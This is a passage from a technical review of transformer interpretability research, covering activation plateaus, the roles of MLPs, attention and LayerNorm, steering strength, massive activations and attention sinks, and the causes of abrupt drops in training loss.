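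This shows that a transformer can have plateaus without LayerNorm, but it doesn't show whether LayerNorm helps create them in a model that has it. The extra training could have taught the MLPs to do what LayerNorm did before. Shinkle and Heimersheim raise this possibility. They also report that the residual stream gets shorter around the boundary in the ordinary model, which could let LayerNorm sharpen the transition. If the stream is 20% shorter there than on the plateaus, LayerNorm's division by length makes the effect of a given sideways change about 25% larger.

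They suggest that the slight loss of sharpness may be due to incomplete retraining. Removing LayerNorm badly disrupted the model at first, and since boundaries sharpen over training, the retraining may have ended before the boundaries fully recovered. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a cleaner comparison, because this one inherited its weights from a model that had it.

Combining the two tests would also help. Freezing every attention output in the variant without LayerNorm leaves the activation function in the MLPs as the only nonlinear operation between the interpolation and the logits, so any boundary would have to come from that function. Shinkle and Heimersheim report the basic interpolation in this variant but no freezing test.

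### What the MLPs do at a boundary

Freezing shows that the boundary needs the MLP outputs to vary, which would also be true if the MLPs merely passed on a bend from elsewhere. Measurements inside the MLPs make that unlikely. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed how sensitive each MLP's output is to its input at every step of the path. The full set of sensitivities is a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the MLP formula given earlier it is

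$$J(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1x + b_1)\big)\,W_1.$$

The weight matrices are the same at every step, so $J$ can change along the path only if the neurons' slopes $\sigma'$ change. In a purely linear block, $J$ would be constant. A sudden jump in the MLP's input would not by itself raise $J$, because $J$ describes how the block responds to a small change at one point, regardless of how the input reached that point.

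They summarized each step with a single number, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This number spiked at the boundary, so the MLPs were most sensitive where the output changed fastest and responded weakly on the plateaus. Sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer, so modest peaks in the same place can combine into a steep boundary at the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim's simplified version of this process produced curves much like the real ones.

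The spikes were wide in early layers and narrow in deep ones because of how the preceding layers move the interpolation steps. The steps start out evenly spaced, but each layer pulls them towards the two ends, so by the deep layers only a few still lie near the boundary, where sensitivity is high. A deep MLP would therefore show a narrower spike on this plot than an early one even if its threshold were just as gradual.

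The single number sums sensitivity over every direction, but the interpolation moves in only one direction at each step, so the number could rise because a block has become more sensitive in directions the path never takes. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the step, which would show how much the block stretches the path itself.

They also counted how many neurons switched on or off from one step to the next, using the sign of each neuron's output to tell which state it was in. They divided this count by the distance the MLP's input had moved, because the longer steps at the boundary would otherwise raise the count. The corrected count still showed a medium-sized jump at the boundary in nearly every layer, and none for the pair without plateaus.

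The switch count and the Jacobian are related, but they can peak in different places. In the two-neuron step described earlier, the neurons switch at the corners of the ramp, and the Jacobian is high between them. If the ramp is short enough, both measures peak at the same place. The GPT-2 results fit a version of this in which many neurons switch close together, but a correlation over two prompt pairs cannot show which neurons matter. Testing that would require freezing the neurons that switch at the boundary and comparing the result with freezing an equal number of other neurons.

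### Could attention have made the boundary?

One reader of the post thought it should have been obvious before any experiment that the MLPs create the boundaries. The reader argued that attention only rotates vectors and checks how well they align, so it cannot produce a plateau, and that only the activation function in the MLPs creates a permanent boundary. Shinkle disagreed because attention's softmax curve has a plateau at each end with a boundary between them.

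Shinkle supported this by constructing an example in which attention produces plateaus. One residual stream vector produced a query that matched the key of the third token in a text, and another produced a query that matched the key of the sixth. Interpolating between the two vectors gave attention outputs with clear plateaus. On this account, attention's small role in GPT-2 Large is a finding about that model and those prompts, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

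An attention head can abruptly change the features within one token's vector, even though its softmax acts along the sequence of tokens. The head adds a weighted average of value vectors to the residual stream, so when its weight moves abruptly from one token to another, every feature on which their value vectors differ changes abruptly too. However, a head can only switch between information already present at some token, while an MLP can compute a step in any direction its weights allow.

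Shinkle is right about the architecture, so the choice of prompts matters. The experiment changes only the last token's vector, so the earlier tokens' keys and values stay the same at every layer and every value of $\alpha$. Apart from the last token's attention to itself, attention can only mix a fixed set of vectors in different proportions.

A softmax could still switch between earlier words, but there is little need for that in these prompts. Both begin with "The house was", and continuing the sentence after "big" instead of "in" hardly depends on retrieving information from a different one of those three words. Most of the difference lies in the last word, which the MLPs at that position can process on their own. The freezing test therefore shows only that attention does not create the boundary in a task where attention barely needs to change.

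### Prompts that would give attention more to do

A fairer test would keep the same interpolation but use a text in which the last token determines where an attention head should attend. One example is the pair "Anna Brown met Peter Stone. Later that day, Anna" and the same text ending in "Peter". The likely next words are "Brown" and "Stone", and an induction head can supply them by attending to the surname that followed the same first name earlier in the text. Somewhere along the path from "Anna" to "Peter", that head's attention has to shift from one surname to the other.

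Freezing the attention outputs would probably destroy the boundary here, even if attention only carried a step that the MLPs had made. Plotting the difference between the head's scores for the two surnames against $\alpha$, together with the softmax weights, could help show whether attention made the step itself. If the scores change smoothly and the weights jump, the softmax made the step. If the scores already jump, an earlier block made it, and the head's query passed it on.

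A second design would interpolate an earlier token and still read the output at the last position. That token's keys and values would change, and the change could reach the output only through attention. Freezing all the attention outputs would therefore hold the output constant and make $d$ zero divided by zero. The researcher should instead freeze only the attention patterns, which still lets the changed values through.

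These tests may well still show that the MLPs are the main source of the sharp boundaries. In the house prompts, the MLPs created them on their own, and all 36 MLP layers would also act on whatever information attention retrieved. But until someone runs such a test, the GPT-2 Large result supports a claim about processing at a single token and provides little evidence about prompts in which the model must choose between pieces of its context.

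### Evidence from newer models

Researchers have since found plateaus in many newer models, mostly without testing which blocks cause them. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) and a follow-up measured how far a researcher must rotate an activation before a late layer responds. The first paper reports a suppressed response to small rotations in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. In Gemma, the plateaus were stronger for rotations at layer 2 than at layer 8, which agrees with the finding from GPT-2 Large that more intervening layers make a sharper boundary. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the one exception among the models they looked at, but they interpolated between prompts in a straight line, so the difference may come from the method or from the version of the model.

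The follow-up, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, covers six model families and asks about the shape of a plateau's edge. They pushed activations along two directions at once. Let $u$ and $v$ be the push along each direction, as a fraction of the push that would leave the plateau along that direction alone. They fitted the edge with the curve

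$$|u|^p + |v|^p = 1.$$

With $p = 2$ the edge is a circle in these units, and a mixture of the two directions leaves the plateau as easily as either one. With a larger $p$ the edge bulges towards a square, as it would if each direction had its own threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for directions that represent a concept, such as gender or a language, and 2.03 for random directions. The effect is modest, since at 2.42 an even mixture must be only about 6% larger to leave the plateau than it would at $p = 2$.

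LayerNorm alone should give an exponent near 2, because it treats all sideways directions alike apart from its learned scale and the subtraction of the mean. The higher exponent for concepts suggests that learned thresholds help shape the edge. It doesn't show where those thresholds are, because neurons and attention keys could both single out particular directions, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not freeze the MLP or attention blocks.

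The closest thing to a replication of the freezing result is in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which studied Llama 3, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They write that the effect comes mainly from the MLPs, based on their own observations and those of Shinkle and Heimersheim. They give no freezing curves or figures for this, so it is an informed opinion.

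Their main experiments move an activation vector around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measure how fast the output of a few layers changes with the angle. On a circle through two real activations, meaning ones the model actually produced, the speed was low near each and peaked at a boundary between them. This peak was generally missing on circles through two artificial activations, made by shuffling coordinates between real ones or by random sampling. Depending on the model, a real pair had a higher peak than an artificial pair with a probability of 0.938 to 0.996.

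Finlayson and colleagues believed that the MLPs were responsible, so in some experiments they deleted the context and left only the current token and a beginning-of-text marker. Llama still showed two separate low-speed regions along the direction from English to Chinese. Boundaries therefore survive without earlier text, which is stronger evidence against a role for context than the house prompts provide. Attention could still be involved, because a head that attends to two positions has the S-shaped softmax described earlier and could switch between the marker and the current token. Freezing the attention outputs in the same experiment would test this.

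Another way to show that plateaus do not require attention in principle would be to find them in trained networks without it, though a language model might still use attention to produce them. In *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, an undergraduate thesis proposal, Nonaka (2026) plans to train small residual networks without attention and look for plateaus. Nonaka defines the plateau of an activation $a$ as the connected region around $a$ in which every point's output lies within a distance $r$ of the output for $a$. Nonaka argues that such a region exists at every depth because each layer is continuous, and that more layers should make it larger. Such a region does exist in any continuous network, even an untrained one. But continuity does not imply that the region grows with depth, and the nearly straight curves that Janiak and colleagues found in untrained models are a reason to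 doubt that it generally does.

### Steering a model across a boundary

Plateaus also matter for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. If steering works by moving an activation across a boundary, a vector that is too small should do little and one that is too large might overshoot. Finlayson and colleagues tested this at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 with a vector from the average English activation to the average Chinese one. Along that direction, the most likely next token changed from English to Chinese script when the activation moved from one region to the other.

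They then set the strength for each token to land at the slowest point of the next region, and compared this with the best single strength from a tuning set. On web text unlike the tuning data, the model's top choice was a Chinese token 77.9% of the time with the per-token strength and 74.8% with the fixed one. Choosing the best strength for every token in hindsight gave 82.4%. The gain is small but in the direction expected from the theory, and it suggests that the boundaries affect what the model writes. A comment on *Finding features in Transformers* describes something similar in Qwen 3, where the share of Mandarin output peaked at about 80% for a rotation of about 20 degrees, close to where the internal response peaked.

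Very strong steering produces a flat stretch of a different kind, and here LayerNorm is the cause. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that normalisation keeps part of the response bounded however large the strength gets. If $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(x + \alpha v) = \mathrm{LN}(v + x/\alpha) \to \mathrm{LN}(v)$$

as $\alpha$ grows, so every later block ends up with the same input whatever the text was. If $x$ and $v$ have equal length and stand at right angles, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 turns the stream by 45 degrees, while raising it from 5 to 20 turns it by only about 8. Finlayson and colleagues ran into this when they tried straight paths, and it is one reason they moved to circles. A researcher who froze blocks along a long straight path could mistake this saturation for an activation plateau and then search the MLPs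 for a boundary that normalisation had produced.

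## Which blocks make activations jump from one layer to the next?

In a single run of a trained model, the vector at the first token, which in many models is a marker for the beginning of the text, can become a thousand times longer within a layer or two. Most of the growth is in a few coordinates, whose values researchers call massive activations. These values stay large through most of the network and usually shrink near the end. Delimiters such as full stops sometimes have massive activations too.

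Two other changes tend to appear at about the same depth as the massive activation. Many attention heads start putting most of their weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink, and the vectors at all positions, taken together, collapse onto very few directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found all three changes together in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. They argue that the massive activation causes the other two.

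A sink lets a head output almost nothing. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so they can't all be zero, but a head can put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In a toy task from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), queries that needed no update from attention put 99.3% of their weight on the first token, compared with 1.2% for queries that did need one.

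### Measuring sinks and compression

Let $A_{t0}$ be the weight with which position $t$ reads from the first token, which has index 0. In a text of $T$ tokens, a head's sink score is the average of these weights:

$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{t0}.$$

The sink rate of a layer is the share of its heads with a score of at least 0.3.

To measure compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stack the residual stream vectors of all tokens into a matrix $X$, one row per token. Its squared singular values $\sigma_j^2$ divide the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures most. The entropy is

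$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

It is high when the rows spread over many directions and zero when they all lie along one.

One very long row is enough to make the entropy collapse. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the other squared lengths. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

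where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that any single direction can capture, and the first token's own direction already captures $M + \alpha R$.

For example, 100 vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, have an entropy of 6.6 bits, the maximum. If one becomes 100 times longer, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits, about 2% of the maximum, although the other 99 haven't changed. So a drop in this measure is not evidence that the model has discarded information about the rest of the text.

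### Removing one MLP output from one token

To test their explanation, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP's contribution to the first token at the layer where the jump occurs. They kept the attention block's contribution, so the update became

$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_0).$$

They did this in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, whereas it is normally at least a hundred times longer. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, normally 0.85 to 1, was 0 throughout the network. (Their related plots show normalised entropy, so 0.5 probably means half the maximum and not half a bit.)

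This test is much narrower than the one Shinkle and Heimersheim ran in GPT-2 Large, where they froze every MLP. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so its MLPs produce 32,000 output vectors on a 1,000-token text, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed just one of them. Freezing every MLP could have shown that the sinks depend on MLP outputs, but not which layer and token those outputs come from.

The ablation replaced the block's output with zero. Replacing it with its average over many texts would have left the jump in place, because the massive activation is nearly the same whatever the text.

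The sink result is more informative than the entropy result. A single long vector is enough to make entropy collapse, so shortening it removes the cause given in the theorem. No such theorem links the vector's length to the attention pattern, so the sinks could have remained after the vector was shortened.

The disappearance of the attention sinks also helps establish the causal order. A change to the first token's stream can reach other positions only through attention in later layers. When the MLP's output is missing, the heads in those layers compute a different key for the first token and no longer attend to it. So although sinks are attention patterns, in this model they depend on an earlier MLP.

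The link between massive activations and sinks is weaker in other models. Across the six models, the layer-to-layer change in the first token's length correlated at −0.9 with the change in entropy, but only at 0.58 with the change in sink rate one layer later. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also report that in some cases sinks persisted after the ablation undid the compression.

### Jumps in several stages

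Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up massive activations in stages. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated the MLPs in the first and sixth to eighth layers of Pythia, and in the fourth and fifth layers of Qwen2. Removing the MLP's contribution at a single stage only partly reduced the compression, but removing it at every stage eliminated the compression. Testing one layer at a time in these models would therefore turn up several partial causes, as in the earlier example of ten mildly bent layers.

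In Pythia, they also capped the largest values at various levels instead of removing them. Lower caps generally gave higher entropy and fewer sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable. This supports a causal role for activation size, at least in that model.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations emerge in a single layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. But when they removed that layer's MLP, a large first-token activation still appeared in the middle of the network and faded only in deeper layers. They suggest that earlier components can temporarily produce large activations. This explanation fits poorly with a single source, and a later layer might equally have produced some of the growth.

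The location of the jump in Llama is also less certain than the ablation suggests. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the ablation in Llama 3 8B was in the first layer. The two groups studied different versions of the model and use different criteria for a jump. In Gemma 7B, no MLP has to lengthen the first token's vector, because all the token vectors start out long and the model shortens the others.

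### Which weights write the jump

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the jump to particular weights in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs write the large values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the large values first appear in layer 7, where Shi and colleagues also place the jump.

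These models have gated MLPs, which compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$, which is close to $z$ itself when $z$ is large and positive. Sun and colleagues find that SiLU changes little when the MLP writes a massive activation. The block then multiplies two linear functions of $h$, and for the affected coordinates the output is roughly

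$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2.$$

The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all of these coordinates, so they grow together and in fixed proportions. The factor $\lambda_k$ is much larger for them than for ordinary coordinates.

The square makes the MLP highly selective. The normalisation before the block is RMSNorm, which works like LayerNorm but does not subtract the mean. Ignoring its learned scale, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). The squared dot product with $s$ therefore averages 1 for vectors in random directions, but reaches 4,096 for a vector that points exactly along $s$. As a result, the MLP can respond thousands of times more strongly to a token whose vector lines up with $s$.

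According to Sun and colleagues, attention blocks turn the first token's vector towards $s$ before the MLP amplifies it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the softmax has no effect. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the token's normalised vector in every text. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

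Attention may therefore be necessary for the jump even though the MLP writes the large values. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues kept the attention contribution in place, so they didn't test its role. Sun and colleagues infer that role from the weights and the vectors' directions. A direct test would remove the early attention outputs from the first token alone and check whether the MLP still writes the large values.

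RMSNorm's learned scale also contributes to the jump. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's normalised vector at layer 7 is concentrated on the coordinates that RMSNorm scales up most. When they removed the RMSNorm before the MLP, the massive activation remained but was much smaller.

### Sinks without massive activations

Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations produce attention sinks more through the direction of the first token's vector than through its size. A few coordinates are so much larger than the rest that, after normalisation, the vector is almost identical in every text, and heads can learn queries that match its nearly constant key. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a more direct route, in which the large values carry over into the first token's key, the key's product with any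 query is large, and the softmax then gives that token nearly all the weight. But normalisation comes between the residual stream and the key, and it removes most of the difference in size.

To test whether sinks can form without massive activations, they trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing part of the design each time. Their sink ratio is the share of the model's heads that give some token in the first half of a 64-token text an average attention weight above 0.3.

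| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| MLPs with GELU and no gate | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Linear layers instead of MLPs | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks instead of MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Normalised block outputs, queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

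Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated the massive activations, but most of the sinks remained. Computing the training loss only at positions with a long context made the activations larger and left far fewer sinks. This suggests that a model that can learn to do without one can still have the other. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another experiment in which changing how the value weights learn suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted.

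MLPs make the growth of large activations abrupt. Models without ordinary MLPs still developed large activations, but these were smaller and built up gradually over several layers. MLPs with either activation function concentrated the growth in a single step.

These results are consistent with the ablation in Llama 3 8B. Its heads had learned to recognise the first token by a vector that the MLP writes, and the ablation removed that vector without any further training in which they could learn another way. The models that Sun and colleagues trained could learn an alternative during training. Llama 3 8B therefore depends on the massive activation once trained, although a different model need not.

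*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that skipping all the MLP blocks reduced attention to the first token from about 0.56 to 0.28, while removing the vector that marks the first position reduced it to 0.02. GPT-2's attention sink therefore depends mainly on position, and the MLPs strengthen it. Some of the drop to 0.28 may come from general damage, because skipping every MLP disrupts the model much more than removing one block's output.

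### Stages of computation by depth

Massive activations are also part of a broader claim that transformers process text in distinct stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm.

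From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that the model processes text in four stages. It first combines tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text, turns those features into predictions, and finally sharpens the predictions. Lad and colleagues place a shift from attention-heavy to MLP-heavy computation between the second and third stages, around the middle of the network.

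Deleting or swapping layers cannot establish that shift, because each layer contains both an attention block and an MLP block. Lad and colleagues also compare the lengths of the two blocks' output vectors and find that attention's share is larger in early layers. But a longer output isn't necessarily more important. The late blocks that cancel a massive activation write very large vectors, so an average that included the first token could make the late MLPs' share look larger than it is on ordinary text. Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy.

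Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead divide the network into three stages. They propose that attention mixes information broadly over roughly the first 20% of the layers, sinks limit the mixing until about 85% of the way through the network, and the last layers refine the prediction. The boundary between the first two stages has some causal support, because removing the MLP output that creates the jump in Llama 3 8B also removes the sinks and the compression.

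The evidence for the last boundary is only observational, and accounts of it differ. Sun and colleagues find that late blocks cancel the massive activation, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the first token's vector often stays long and the other tokens' vectors grow to match it. Removing the late MLP outputs from the first token would test whether attention needs the cancellation to move away from the sink.

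## Which components hold back a sudden drop in training loss?

A component holds back a drop in training loss if the drop would come sooner with that component already learned. A trained transformer may need all its blocks for a task even though only one of them held back the drop. Ablating the trained model can show which blocks it needs, but finding the one that held back the drop requires changing the training run.

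Researchers have mostly tried this on small transformers with artificial tasks, where they know the right answer and can often work out where a perfect model would attend.

### Filling in the missing numbers of a matrix

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a model to fill in missing numbers in 7×7 matrices. The model had four layers with eight heads each and followed the design of BERT, a language model in which every position can read from all the others. Each matrix had rank 2, so all its rows were weighted sums of the same two rows. Because 24 numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, the input, which contained about 34 of the 49 entries on average, was usually enough to work out the rest.

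The loss stayed on a plateau until about step 15,000 and then fell sharply. Gopalani and colleagues compared the final model, from step 50,000, with a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) from step 4,000. The early model copied the visible entries and answered 0 for the missing ones. Its squared error on the missing entries was 0.2236, almost exactly the variance of an entry, which is the error expected from answering 0. Each entry is a sum of two products whose factors are uniform between −1 and 1. A factor has a variance of 1/3, so an entry has a variance of $2 \times (1/3)^2 \approx 0.222$.

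To measure what attention contributed, they replaced every attention pattern with a uniform one, which gave all 49 positions equal weight. They also swapped the query, key and value weights between the two models. Finally, they shuffled the final model's positional embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each entry's place in the matrix.

| Model | Change | Error on visible entries | Error on missing entries |
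|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | None | 0.00034 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Uniform attention | 0.00032 | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Attention weights from step 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000 | None | 0.000092 | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000 | Uniform attention | 0.0037 | 0.2183 |
| Step 50,000 | Attention weights from step 4,000 | 0.00095 | not reported |
| Step 50,000 | Shuffled positional embeddings | 0.00024 | 0.5687 |

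Making the model's attention uniform did not affect its performance before the drop, but afterward it raised the error on missing entries almost to its plateau level. Most of that effect came from nine heads in the second and third layers that read only from visible entries. Making attention uniform in just those heads raised the error from 0.0142 to 0.1885.

Uniform attention might also do damage by giving later blocks vectors unlike any they normally receive. As a check, Gopalani and colleagues ran the final model on $-X$, the matrix $X$ with all its signs reversed, but replaced the attention heads' outputs with those from a run on $X$. Both matrices have the same rank and come from the same distribution, so the replacement vectors were similar to those the later blocks normally receive. At the missing entries, the model's output matched $X$ with an error of 0.014 and $-X$ with an error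 of 0.81. The final model's answers therefore depend on the outputs of its attention heads.

But that doesn't mean attention is the slow part. Shuffling the positional embeddings did even more harm, raising the error to more than twice that of always answering 0.

The weight swap looks like a more direct test of timing. Putting the final attention weights into the early model did not fix it, and Gopalani and colleagues conclude that attention has little effect on the output at that stage. However, the test cannot show what the right attention patterns would have done, because query and key weights produce those patterns only from the right inputs. A head needs the positional embeddings to find the entries in its own row, and these had not yet taken on their final structure at step 4,000. The transplanted weights therefore probably produced patterns quite unlike those in the final model. For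 the opposite swap, the paper reports only the error on visible entries, which is weak evidence because copying hardly needs attention.

### Retraining one component with the rest already solved

In a second set of experiments, Gopalani and colleagues reset one component to random weights and trained it while keeping everything else frozen at its final weights. The MLPs and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each number) learned without a plateau. Attention still had a plateau and then a sudden drop, but the drop came earlier than in the original run. Positional embeddings had the longest plateau, which ended just before step 40,000.

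So the MLPs can learn their part immediately if the rest of the model is already trained, but attention can't, even when every other component is trained. This rules out the explanation that attention is easy to learn and was delayed during the original plateau only because the MLPs were untrained.

These times don't apply to the original run. The positional embeddings took nearly 40,000 steps with everything else solved, while the whole model had needed about 15,000 steps from scratch. This is probably because the frozen heads work with only one arrangement of positions, which the new embeddings had to match. In the original run, heads and embeddings changed together, so they could use any arrangement that suited both.

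The test also doesn't show which component triggered the drop at step 15,000. No component had its final weights during the plateau, so the model was never in the state the test creates. Attention might have become useful only once the MLPs had partly learned to process its output, or the reverse. Resuming the original run just before the drop with one component frozen would come closer to answering this, although the frozen weights would still depend on that run's random initialization.

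Checkpoints from the original run suggest the order in which the components developed. The token embeddings were close to their final arrangement well before the drop, which fits with the early model's ability to copy numbers. In a two-dimensional plot of the positional embeddings, entries from the same column formed clusters only from step 20,000 on, after the drop. Clusters this clear therefore cannot have caused the drop, but a weaker version of the same structure may have existed earlier without showing in the plot.

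A variant of the experiment suggests that the important step is learning to move information between positions. Gopalani and colleagues also trained a two-layer GPT-style model, which reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the full one. Its loss dropped suddenly when it learned to copy the visible entries, which requires attention because each entry has to be retrieved from an earlier position. The BERT-style model writes each answer at the position of the entry itself, so it can copy without attention, and it learned to do so early and without a sudden drop.

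### Starting with the final attention patterns

The reverse experiment is to solve one component and train the rest. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* does this for a simple task in which the model reads 16 numbers, repeats the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The model has one layer and a single head without a softmax. In a perfect solution, each answer reads only from the one or two numbers it depends on. If $\Omega$ is the set of these correct pairs of positions and $A_{ij}$ the weight with which position $i$ reads from position $j$, then the progress of attention is

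$$\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}.$$

This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. It grew noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved.

To test whether slow attention caused the plateau, the experimenters multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant during training. The model learned faster with a factor of 10, while the plateau lasted much longer with a factor of 0.2 or 0.5. The paper shows these changes as training curves without giving the plateau's length, but it does give figures for a related symptom. During the plateau, the vectors at different output positions become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 would mean the same direction). With a factor of 10 from the start, the similarity peaked at about 0.6 and soon fell.

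The speed-up is better evidence than the delay, because weakening almost any necessary component would slow learning. But the speed-up may have another explanation. Without a softmax, the attention weights don't have to add up to one, so multiplying some of them by 10 doesn't reduce the others. The multiplication also strengthens the signal that reaches later parts of the model and the gradients that flow back, which might speed up learning by itself.

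A further experiment avoids that problem. The experimenters froze the embeddings, the LayerNorm before attention, and the query and key weights at their final values, then trained the rest from random weights. The model learned much faster and had no significant plateau. Also freezing the head's value and output weights made learning only slightly faster. The plateau remained when they instead froze the MLP at its final values, or the embeddings and the map to logits at theirs. The run with frozen embeddings is an important control because the first run, which had no significant plateau, also used the final embeddings.

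The two retraining designs complement each other. In the sum task, starting with the right attention and embeddings was enough to remove the plateau, but in the matrix task the plateau remained when the model started with everything except the right attention.

The paper also looks for signs of the plateau in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between vectors at different output positions started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. At that stage, many of the outputs just repeated one token. OLMo 2 7B had a similarity of about 0.93 at step 150, its earliest available checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600. These runs show that larger models go through a similar state early in training, but they don't establish its cause because nobody altered attention in them.

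### Learning facts about people

The most convincing experiment on attention so far uses a larger model and a task closer to language. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. The biographies stated six attributes of each person, such as birthplace and employer, in varied wording. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest value possible without knowing anything about individuals. The model began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau.

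Researchers trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns throughout training with those of one reference checkpoint. When the checkpoint came from after the loss plateau, the new model had no plateau. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came from, the faster the new model learned.

This test avoids an ambiguity in the matrix task's weight swap. Zucchet and colleagues transferred the finished attention patterns, so it didn't matter that the new model's vectors were still random. The plateau therefore depends on where the model attends. But the reference model used its own embeddings and MLPs to compute those patterns, so any of the weights that determine where it attends could have been the slow ones.

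Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those from an untrained model. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to read the words that indicate the attribute type, such as "works for", because these are enough to predict which answers are common. It then pays less attention to the person's name. Attention to the name gradually recovers during the plateau.

They argue that this slows the rest of the model because training corrects a token's vector only to the extent that the prediction depends on it. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, each token of the name gets 1% of the weight, and the correction that reaches it through the head's values shrinks in proportion. The MLPs at the name's position, which would store the facts, therefore receive very little useful signal until attention shifts to the name.

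The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, which suggests another cause: the model may have to train on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that facts belong to individuals. The patched model learned from the same kind of data without a plateau, but its borrowed attention patterns already reflected this. Both explanations may be right, with the data determining how soon attention gets a useful signal. Consistent with this, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

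Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases when they replaced attention with a recurrent network, which passes information along the text step by step. The plateau therefore probably doesn't require the softmax or the product of queries and keys. The slow step may be learning which earlier information to use, whatever mechanism carries it.

Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) on masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in ordinary text, as BERT does. During a sharp drop in loss, the models formed attention heads that follow grammatical relations, and they later improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this attention structure delayed the improvement, which shows, as in the sum task, that learning made use of the structure. If supplying the structure early made the models improve on the grammar test sooner, that would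 be stronger evidence that attention was the slow part.

### Why attention might learn slowly

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* leaves open why attention learns slowly. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, derive an answer for one task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The model first predicts the next state from how often each state has occurred in the sequence, and the loss levels off. If the training data come from enough different chains, the model then suddenly learns to base its predictions on what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction circuit.

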